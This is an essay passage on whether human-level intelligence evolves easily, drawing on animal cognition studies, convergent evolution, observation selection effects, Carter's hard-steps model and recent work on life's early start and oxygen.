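A small difference in memory capacity can determine whether an animal has an ability at all. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of the repeating pattern ABAB, which an animal that can hold only three items in memory can't recognise. The same may be true of following a program. Someone working through a Turing machine's table has to keep in mind the current state, the symbol she has just read and what to do next. An animal that can hold only two of these might fail completely, however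 simple the table. This would fit Deutsch's idea that a gradual improvement can lead to a sudden jump.

Humans don't do better on every memory test, however. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa showed that a young chimpanzee, Ayumu, was better than university students at recalling the positions of numerals flashed on a screen for a fifth of a second. Later studies found that people could match him with practice, so this is only a small problem for the theory. A larger problem is that nobody has shown that extra capacity alone would make an ape as teachable as a child.

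Apes are teachable to some extent. In the 1990s Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues tested Kanzi, a bonobo raised around spoken English, with 660 mostly unfamiliar requests, such as putting one object in another. He carried out 72% correctly, and a two-year-old girl carried out 66%. So Kanzi could follow simple spoken instructions, which counts against Casares's claim that animal communication has nothing between fixed signals and a complete language. But nobody taught him to follow an instruction like "repeat this until the bowl is empty, then go back to the second step", and universal computation needs such loops and conditions.

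### Pencil and paper

The person on whom Turing modelled his machine could use as much paper as necessary. Without paper, most people can't multiply two four-digit numbers.

Suppose someone simulates Neary and Woods's 15-state machine in her head and can keep track of a tape with seven binary symbols, about as many items as working memory holds. There are 128 possible tapes, seven positions for the head and 15 states, which makes 13,440 combinations. By the time the machine has taken that many steps, it must have stopped, repeated itself or needed more tape than she can remember. Long-term memory can extend this a good deal, as when people recite epic poems or play chess blindfolded, but she would have to memorise every change to the tape without mistakes, so for practical purposes a person needs paper to be a universal computer.

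Casares ignores limits on memory when he counts humans as universal computers, so he has to ignore them for other animals too. That doesn't make a crow a universal computer, because it can't learn to calculate on paper, even with an unlimited supply. People gain so much from paper because they can learn rules for reading and writing on it.

If universality depended on full writing, people would have lacked it until about 5,000 years ago, but simpler memory aids are much older. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* estimates that sequences of signs made by hunter-gatherers in Central Europe could carry roughly as much information as the earliest forerunners of cuneiform writing in Mesopotamia. That doesn't show that anyone calculated with the signs, but their makers could at least have used them to store information outside their heads. Pebbles, knots and other people's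 memories can also store information.

### What culture adds

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks individual brains get too much credit for human cleverness. He argues that people are clever because they can draw on a shared "cultural brain" built up over generations (Harvard Magazine, *What Makes Humans Smart?*, 2023). *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023) also attributes human success to shared information, and explicitly not to "raw computational capacities".

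Culture can add to people's abilities. Number words, for example, seem to help people keep track of exact quantities, much as a tally on paper does. In 2008 Michael Frank and colleagues tested the Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose language has no words for exact numbers. Adults could match a row of objects one for one while they could see it, but made more mistakes when they had to remember it.

The timing of human population growth also counts against explaining our numbers by universality alone. Casares guesses that humans became Turing complete between 60,000 and 200,000 years ago. Yet there were probably only a few million people when farming began, about 12,000 years ago, and the population didn't reach a billion until around 1800. If universality caused this growth, most of it came tens of thousands of years later, presumably because people first had to invent farming, writing and medicine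 and pass them on.

But culture can't be the whole explanation, because other apes don't benefit from it nearly as much. In the 1930s Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son for nine months. She learned to respond to many spoken phrases but never to speak. This may be partly because chimpanzees have difficulty producing speech, but apes that learned hand signs or symbols also fell far short of human language. Children can learn the language and arithmetic of whatever society they grow up in, so they must inherit something that makes them unusually easy to teach.

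The available evidence therefore supports Casares's claim that humans are the only universal species if "universal" means able to learn any explicit procedure and carry it out with enough paper and time. It doesn't show that the human brain contains a special device for universal computation. Greater memory and a talent for learning from others might be enough, and researchers have found weaker forms of both in other animals.

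## How often complex intelligence evolves

Crows, octopuses and bees share apes' good memory and talent for learning to some degree, although their ancestors split from ours hundreds of millions of years ago. If these animals evolved their abilities separately, that supports premise 5, the claim that capable programs turn up readily. Biologists call the independent appearance of similar traits in different lineages *convergent evolution*, as when insects, birds and bats each evolved wings.

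### Clever animals on distant branches

In 2007 Natacha Mendes, Daniel Hanus and Josep Call showed five orangutans a peanut floating out of reach in a clear tube. On the first trial, all five fetched water in their mouths and spat it into the tube until they could reach the peanut. Apes can also plan. In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Call reported that some bonobos and orangutans kept a tool they would need up to 14 hours later.

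Apes may owe these abilities to an ancestor they share with us, so they are weak evidence of convergence. Crows are better evidence, because their last common ancestor with humans lived about 300 million years ago, according to Shulman and Bostrom. In 2002 Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik gave a New Caledonian crow called Betty a straight wire and a tube with a small bucket of food at the bottom. In nine of ten valid trials, she bent the wire into a hook and lifted the bucket out. She may not have invented the method from nothing, though. In 2016 Christian Rutz and colleagues found that 10 of 18 wild-caught crows of the same species bent flexible plant stems into tools.

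Ravens also seem to plan. Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported in 2017 that ravens chose a tool they would need 17 hours later. Critics replied that the birds might just have learned to value the tool because it had always led to food.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived much earlier, at least 560 million years ago, and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very simple nervous system. Some octopuses now carry coconut shells across the seabed to hide in later. In 2021 Alexandra Schnell and colleagues let six cuttlefish, which are relatives of the octopus, choose between eating a piece of prawn immediately and waiting for a live shrimp, which they preferred. Their maximum waits ranged from 50 to 130 seconds, and the cuttlefish that could wait longer also did better on a separate learning task.

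Even bees, with just under a million neurons, can improve on a technique they have watched. In 2017 Olli Loukola, Lars Chittka and colleagues trained bumblebees to roll a ball to a target for sugar water. Other bees watched a trained bee move the farthest of three balls. On their own turn, they usually moved the nearest ball, even if it was a different colour, so they had learned something about the goal as well as the movements.

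### Bird brains and mammal brains

A crow's brain is small, but bird neurons are tightly packed. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted the neurons in the brains of 28 bird species. The last column below gives the number in the *pallium*, the part of the forebrain that includes the cortex in mammals. The elephant and human figures come from earlier counts by Herculano-Houzel and others, and cover only the cortex.

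| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in pallium or cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven | 14 g | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion |
| Rhesus monkey | 87 g | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |

A macaw has more neurons in its pallium than a rhesus monkey has in its cortex, though its brain weighs only a quarter as much. This makes the cleverness of parrots and crows less surprising. But neuron counts are only a rough guide to intelligence. Elephants have three times as many neurons as people, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, most of them in its arms.

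The mammalian cortex has layers, whereas most of a bird's pallium consists of clusters. Biologists have long disagreed about whether mammals and birds inherited the same circuits from a common ancestor or evolved similar ones separately. Three studies published in *Science* in February 2025 compared the cells in detail. In one, Fernando García-Moreno's group in Spain followed the formation of neurons in the embryos of chicks, mice and geckos. Sensory circuits that do similar jobs in the adult animals formed in different places, at different times and from cells with different patterns of gene activity. The group concluded that birds and mammals had evolved these circuits independently.

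The other two studies complicate this a little. Henrik Kaessmann's group in Heidelberg found that the inhibitory neurons of chickens, which quieten other neurons, closely resemble those of mammals, while many of the excitatory ones have diverged. Stein Aerts's group in Leuven compared the stretches of DNA that switch genes on in each type of cell, and found that some excitatory neurons also match. So birds and mammals probably evolved separate circuits, but partly from cell types they both inherited.

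### Conway Morris, Simpson and Mayr

In his 2003 book *Life's Solution*, the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris argued that only a limited number of designs work well, so evolution repeatedly converges on them. Octopuses and vertebrates, for example, separately evolved eyes with a lens and a retina. In his view, something like human intelligence is likely to evolve wherever life begins. He also thought that life might hardly ever start, which is why the book is subtitled *Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe*.

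The Technium's *Inevitable Minds* argues, for a popular audience, that minds seem inevitable because they have evolved so many times. Its examples include rock ants, which estimate the floor area of a possible nest by laying a scent trail and counting how often they cross it on a second visit. Many narrow skills like this one show that problem-solving evolves easily, but they don't show how often general intelligence evolves.

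The biologists George Gaylord Simpson and Ernst Mayr thought that complex intelligence hardly ever evolves. Simpson argued in a 1964 article, *The Nonprevalence of Humanoids*, that our species resulted from a long chain of particular events that were very unlikely to be repeated elsewhere. Mayr compared intelligence with eyes, which he considered quite probable because he and a colleague had estimated that they evolved at least 40 times. He said that only one of the perhaps 50 billion species that had lived on Earth had developed the kind of intelligence that can build a civilisation.

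Mayr's figure can't be read as a probability of one in 50 billion, because nearly all of those species were microbes, insects and other small creatures that were never close to building a civilisation. If only 20 lineages ever had large brains, long lives and limbs that could handle tools, one success in 20 would be a fairer count. The first species to succeed may also prevent others from following. Humans have taken over the niche of dominant tool-user and may have helped to drive the Neanderthals to extinction. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if this is typical, most civilisations will find no equals on their own planet, even if their kind of intelligence evolves easily.

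### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Intelligence could be very hard to evolve even though it evolved on Earth. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with two possible worlds. In one, most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence. In the other, evolution needs so much luck that only one in 10^1000 planets with life does so. In both worlds, everyone who wonders how easily intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did. This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because observers can find themselves only in places that produced observers.

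Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this bias. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and puts ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand people if it lands tails. You know the setup, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption*, you reason as if you were a random member of the group that exists. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, and after tails only 1% of people are, so your room number favours heads by 100 to 1.

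Under the *Self-Indication Assumption*, your existence is also evidence that many observers exist. Tails creates 100 times as many people as heads, so you should have favoured tails by 100 to 1 before learning your room number. Learning the number favours heads by 100 to 1, so the two factors cancel and heads and tails are equally likely.

With self-sampling alone, we can't infer from the fact that we evolved which of the two worlds we live in. With self-indication, that fact favours the world of easy intelligence by a factor of about 10^1000, because that world contains so many more observers like us. Biological evidence against easy intelligence would then hardly matter, even if it were a trillion trillion to one. Shulman and Bostrom note that many people will object to settling a question about nature almost without looking at nature. That seems a good reason not to rest the case for common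 minds on self-indication.

### What convergence can and can't rule out

Evidence from other lineages partly escapes the selection effect. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, we start out thinking it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers. We could have existed on a planet without bats or dolphins, so finding echolocation here favours the second hypothesis by 100 to 1. The same reasoning applies to intelligence in crows and octopuses, because our existence required intelligence to evolve only in our own lineage.

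Convergence is good evidence that evolving a crow's or an octopus's abilities from a simple nervous system isn't extraordinarily hard. But luck could still have played a large part in at least three places.

Crows, octopuses and people may owe some of their intelligence to the wormlike ancestor from which they all inherited neurons. Neurons may have evolved only once, although some biologists think comb jellies evolved them separately. The ancestor could also have had some less obvious advantage. Similarly, eyes evolved many times, but all of them rely on light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor of animals with eyes already had.

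The way other animals think may also not lead to more general intelligence. A chess program can beat any person without being a step towards a program that can do everything else, and an octopus's brain might likewise be difficult to extend.

There may be a large gap between a crow's intelligence and ours. Evolution has crossed it only in our lineage, and we would observe that it had been crossed there however unlikely that was. In a set of slides, Shulman reduces the possibilities to three: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily from something like a flatworm, the last stretch from an ape or a crow to a human is very hard, or our wormlike ancestor happened to have a brain that was unusually easy to build on. We can't tell from animal experiments which is true.

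### Carter's hard steps

The dates of evolutionary events are another kind of evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, while the Sun will shine steadily for about 10 billion years in all. These figures are surprisingly close. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* observes that different processes drive the evolution of life and of stars, so their timescales have no obvious reason to match.

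Carter compared how long intelligence typically takes to evolve with how long stars last. If it takes much less time, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it takes about as long, the match is a coincidence. If it takes far longer, nearly all stars die before intelligence evolves on their planets, and in the few exceptions it must evolve within the star's lifetime. Carter preferred the third explanation, which implies that minds are very rare among planets.

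His model assumes that evolution had to pass n *hard steps* in a fixed order. A step is hard if the average wait for it would be much longer than the planet stays habitable. Once one step has happened, the next has a small, constant chance of happening in any given year. Call these chances λ₁, λ₂ and so on. The probability that the steps happen in any particular years, provided that they are in the right order, is then approximately

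λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ

Strictly, we should also multiply by the chance that no step happens in the years between, but that is close to 1 because the steps are so hard. The product doesn't depend on the years, so every possible set of dates is about equally likely. On the few planets that complete all the steps, the dates are therefore spread like n times picked at random from the habitable period, T, and put in order.

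The darts divide the line into n + 1 gaps, which all have the same average length. If n + 1 darts land on a circle of circumference T, the gaps between neighbouring darts each average T/(n + 1) by symmetry. Cutting the circle at one of the darts turns it into a line of length T with n darts and the same gaps.

The last gap is the time left after the final step. If the Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and has about 1 billion left, setting 5.5/(n + 1) equal to 1 gives n = 4.5, so the best estimate is four or five hard steps. With four, the steps would happen on average after 1.1, 2.2, 3.3 and 4.4 billion years.

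This estimate is very rough. All n darts must land in the first 4.5 billion years to leave at least 1 billion, which has a probability of (4.5/5.5)^n:

| Hard steps | Average gap | Chance of finishing with at least 1 billion years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 billion years | 82% |
| 4 | 1.1 billion years | 45% |
| 5 | 0.9 billion years | 37% |
| 10 | 0.5 billion years | 13% |
| 20 | 0.3 billion years | 2% |

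Under the model, 20 hard steps are unlikely and hundreds almost impossible, but the model is little help in distinguishing one from ten. Our recent ancestors are also unlikely to have passed several hard steps. If there were four in all and the last has just happened, the chance that any of the other three happened in the 6 million years since our lineage split from that of chimpanzees is about 0.4%.

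The dates also don't show *how* hard the steps were. The economist Robin Hanson illustrated this with a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In a typical successful burglary, the last three might take 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours, even though the fifth lock is on average a hundred times harder than the third. The times are so similar because we hear only about burglars who succeed, and they must have picked every lock quickly to finish within the hour.

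This uncertainty is enormous for planets. The chance of completing n steps in time is about λ₁ × … × λₙ × Tⁿ/n!, where n! is the number of orders in which the steps can happen. If there are four steps and each takes ten times the habitable period on average, about one planet in 240,000 succeeds. If each takes a thousand times the habitable period, about one in 24 trillion succeeds. The successful planets would have nearly the same history in both cases.

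*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) estimates the expected waiting times for several evolutionary transitions, including the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. It combines the dates of these transitions with deliberately vague starting assumptions about how difficult each was, and finds that the expected waiting times probably exceed the Earth's lifetime, "perhaps by many orders of magnitude".

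The selection effect makes that result less informative than it sounds. Very long waits remain plausible in the calculation because the starting assumptions allowed them and the dates can't exclude them. The conclusion also assumes that intelligent life elsewhere would need similar transitions. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that their conclusion would fail if someone could explain the long intervals without rare chance events.

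### Life's early start

Life appeared on Earth soon after the oceans did, but this is only weak evidence that life starts easily, because the selection effect applies here too. If intelligence usually takes about four billion years to evolve from the first cells, then only planets where life began early will have observers. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, found that the answer depended mainly on their assumptions, and that the early date was consistent with life being arbitrarily improbable. Finding a single independent origin of life, on Mars for example, would be much stronger evidence that life starts easily.

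Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, found a comparison that doesn't depend on those assumptions. He compared how well the dates fit the hypothesis that life starts quickly under conditions like the early Earth's and the hypothesis that it starts slowly. To be fair to the slow hypothesis, he assumed that intelligence is a hard step, which makes the selection effect as strong as possible.

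The darts make his result easy to follow. Let t be the time between the first oceans and the first evidence of life. Life must have begun somewhere in that interval, so the fossils tell us how long intelligence took to evolve from it only to within t. If life starts almost at once, one random quantity, the time that intelligence takes, has to fall in a range of length t, and the chance is t/T. If life is slow, its starting date has to fall in such a range as well, and the chance is 2(t/T)². The 2 is there because intelligence must come after life, which excludes half of the possible combinations. Dividing one by the other gives minimum odds in favour of quick life of

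T / 2t

Kipping used 5.3 billion years for T, measured from the first oceans. Earlier evidence of life makes t smaller and raises the odds:

| Evidence of life | Age | Minimum odds that life starts quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Microfossils in Australia | 3.47 billion years | 2.8 to 1 |
| Layered structures in Greenland | 3.7 billion years | 3.8 to 1 |
| Carbon in ancient crystals (disputed) | 4.1 billion years | 8.7 to 1 |
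| Genetic estimate for the ancestor of all living things | 4.2 billion years | 13 to 1 |

The last row comes from a 2024 study by Edmund Moody and colleagues, who estimated the age of our last universal common ancestor from genes that had duplicated before it lived. In *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, Kipping (2025) notes that this estimate raises the odds above 10 to 1, the usual threshold for strong evidence. The odds stay near that level even if life began on Mars and travelled here. Kipping warns that the genetic date is new and may not survive scrutiny, and that planets like the early Earth could be rare.

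In a 2020 paper, Kipping found odds of only 3 to 2 that intelligence would rarely evolve again if we could rerun the Earth's history. He could rule out that intelligence typically evolves much faster than it did here, but not that it usually takes about as long, or that the Earth was extremely lucky. So the early date for life mainly removes one candidate from the list of hard steps, and hardly changes the chances that life, once started, will produce a mind.

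### Waiting for oxygen

Carter rejected the idea that intelligence evolves quickly because he couldn't think of anything that would have delayed our arrival. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) reply in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* that geologists can think of many possible causes of delay. For about the first half of the Earth's history, the air contained almost no oxygen. The highest permanent settlements suggest that people need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level, and the atmosphere has reliably had that much only for about the last 400 million years.

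On this view, each major transition happened fairly soon after conditions allowed it, and there may have been no hard steps. We appeared late because the Earth took a long time to become habitable for us. Changes in temperature, nutrients and the amount of dry land may also have mattered, but Mills and colleagues concentrate on oxygen.

They also have to explain why the main candidates for hard steps seem to have happened only once, since a trait that is easy to evolve ought to appear repeatedly:

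| Candidate | Minimum oxygen, compared with today | Why it might look unique without being hard |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | None | Existing life outcompeted any later start |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | None | The first bacteria to do it crowded out rivals |
| Complex cells | 0.001–0.4% | Similar cells evolved but died out |
| Animals | Perhaps 0.1–1% | Other groups also evolved complex bodies, though of different kinds |
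| Humans | 53–59% | Humans displaced their closest competitors |

An amoeba called *Paulinella* shows how easily evidence of a second origin could vanish. Plants descend from a cell that took in a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago. An ancestor of *Paulinella* independently did the same between 90 and 140 million years ago, though biologists long thought that this had happened only once. We know of only three species descended from that ancestor, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If the same thing had happened two billion years ago and the descendants had died out, we would probably never know.

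This is a good reason to distrust the argument from uniqueness, but it doesn't show that the lost lineages existed. Mills and colleagues say that they haven't refuted the hard-steps model and are offering a testable alternative.

Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts much of the geology and builds it into Carter's model. Cyanobacteria, the first organisms to release oxygen by photosynthesis, evolved perhaps half a billion years before oxygen built up in the air. Complex cells then took more than a billion years to produce large animals. While such changes were under way, the next hard step couldn't happen. If the delays add up to Δ, only T − Δ is left for the random waits, so the average gap becomes (T − Δ)/(n + 1). Setting this equal to the time remaining gives the number of steps:

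| Habitable time left | Total delay | Estimated hard steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years | None | 4.5 |
| 1 billion years | 1.5 billion years | 3 |
| 1.8 billion years | None | 2.5 |
| 1.8 billion years | 1.5 billion years | 1.7 |

The longer figure for the time left is a recent estimate that Kipping cites. Watson's own numbers differ slightly from those in the first two rows and give between two and three steps. He suggests that the steps were oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells and the emergence of humans.

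Watson includes humans, whose late appearance the environmental explanation doesn't fully account for. He sees no fundamental reason why a species capable of technology couldn't have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years. Even after there was enough oxygen for people, such a species took another 400 million years to evolve. That delay could be a sign of a hard step, but it is only about 7% of the Earth's habitable lifetime, and larger brains might have needed that long to evolve gradually anyway.

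The environmental explanation also involves a coincidence. Geology and the ageing of stars are different processes, so it is not obvious why oxygen built up just in time for intelligence to evolve before the Sun grew too hot. Mills and colleagues acknowledge that oxygen might build up faster, more slowly or not at all on other planets. If it usually takes too long, then the Earth was lucky in its geology, and minds are rare even if every biological step is easy.

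### A test on other planets

The two models predict different atmospheres on other planets. If photosynthesis that releases oxygen was a hard step, most inhabited planets should have only simple microbes and an atmosphere with little oxygen, like that of the early Earth. If there are no hard steps, oxygen should be common on inhabited planets that are old enough. If a tenth of such planets had oxygen, astronomers who examined 30 of them would have about a 4% chance of finding none with it, so examining a few dozen would be informative.

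Watson suggests that finding oxygen could refute the hard-steps hypothesis, but he adds that sunlight and minerals can produce oxygen without life. Oxygen and methane together would be stronger evidence of life, because the two gases react with each other and something has to keep replacing them. NASA is planning a telescope, the Habitable Worlds Observatory, that could look for both gases on Earth-like planets.

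Finding oxygen on other planets would tell us much more about how often photosynthesis evolves than about how often intelligence does. Complex cells or human-level intelligence could still be hard steps, so a galaxy with photosynthetic life on many planets might contain only one civilisation. The decisive evidence for intelligence would be signs of technology. Mills and colleagues expect these to be common on old enough planets if there are no hard steps.

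Astronomers haven't found any such signs. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was. The question is pressing because even slow spacecraft could cross the galaxy in about 100 million years, or 1% of its age. Watson thinks the simplest answer is that intelligence is rare. Mills and colleagues reply that searches have covered very few of the places and frequencies where a signal might be. That explains why we haven't heard from a distant civilisation, but it doesn't explain as well why none has ever settled here. Perhaps civilisations seldom travel between stars, or don't last long enough to do so.
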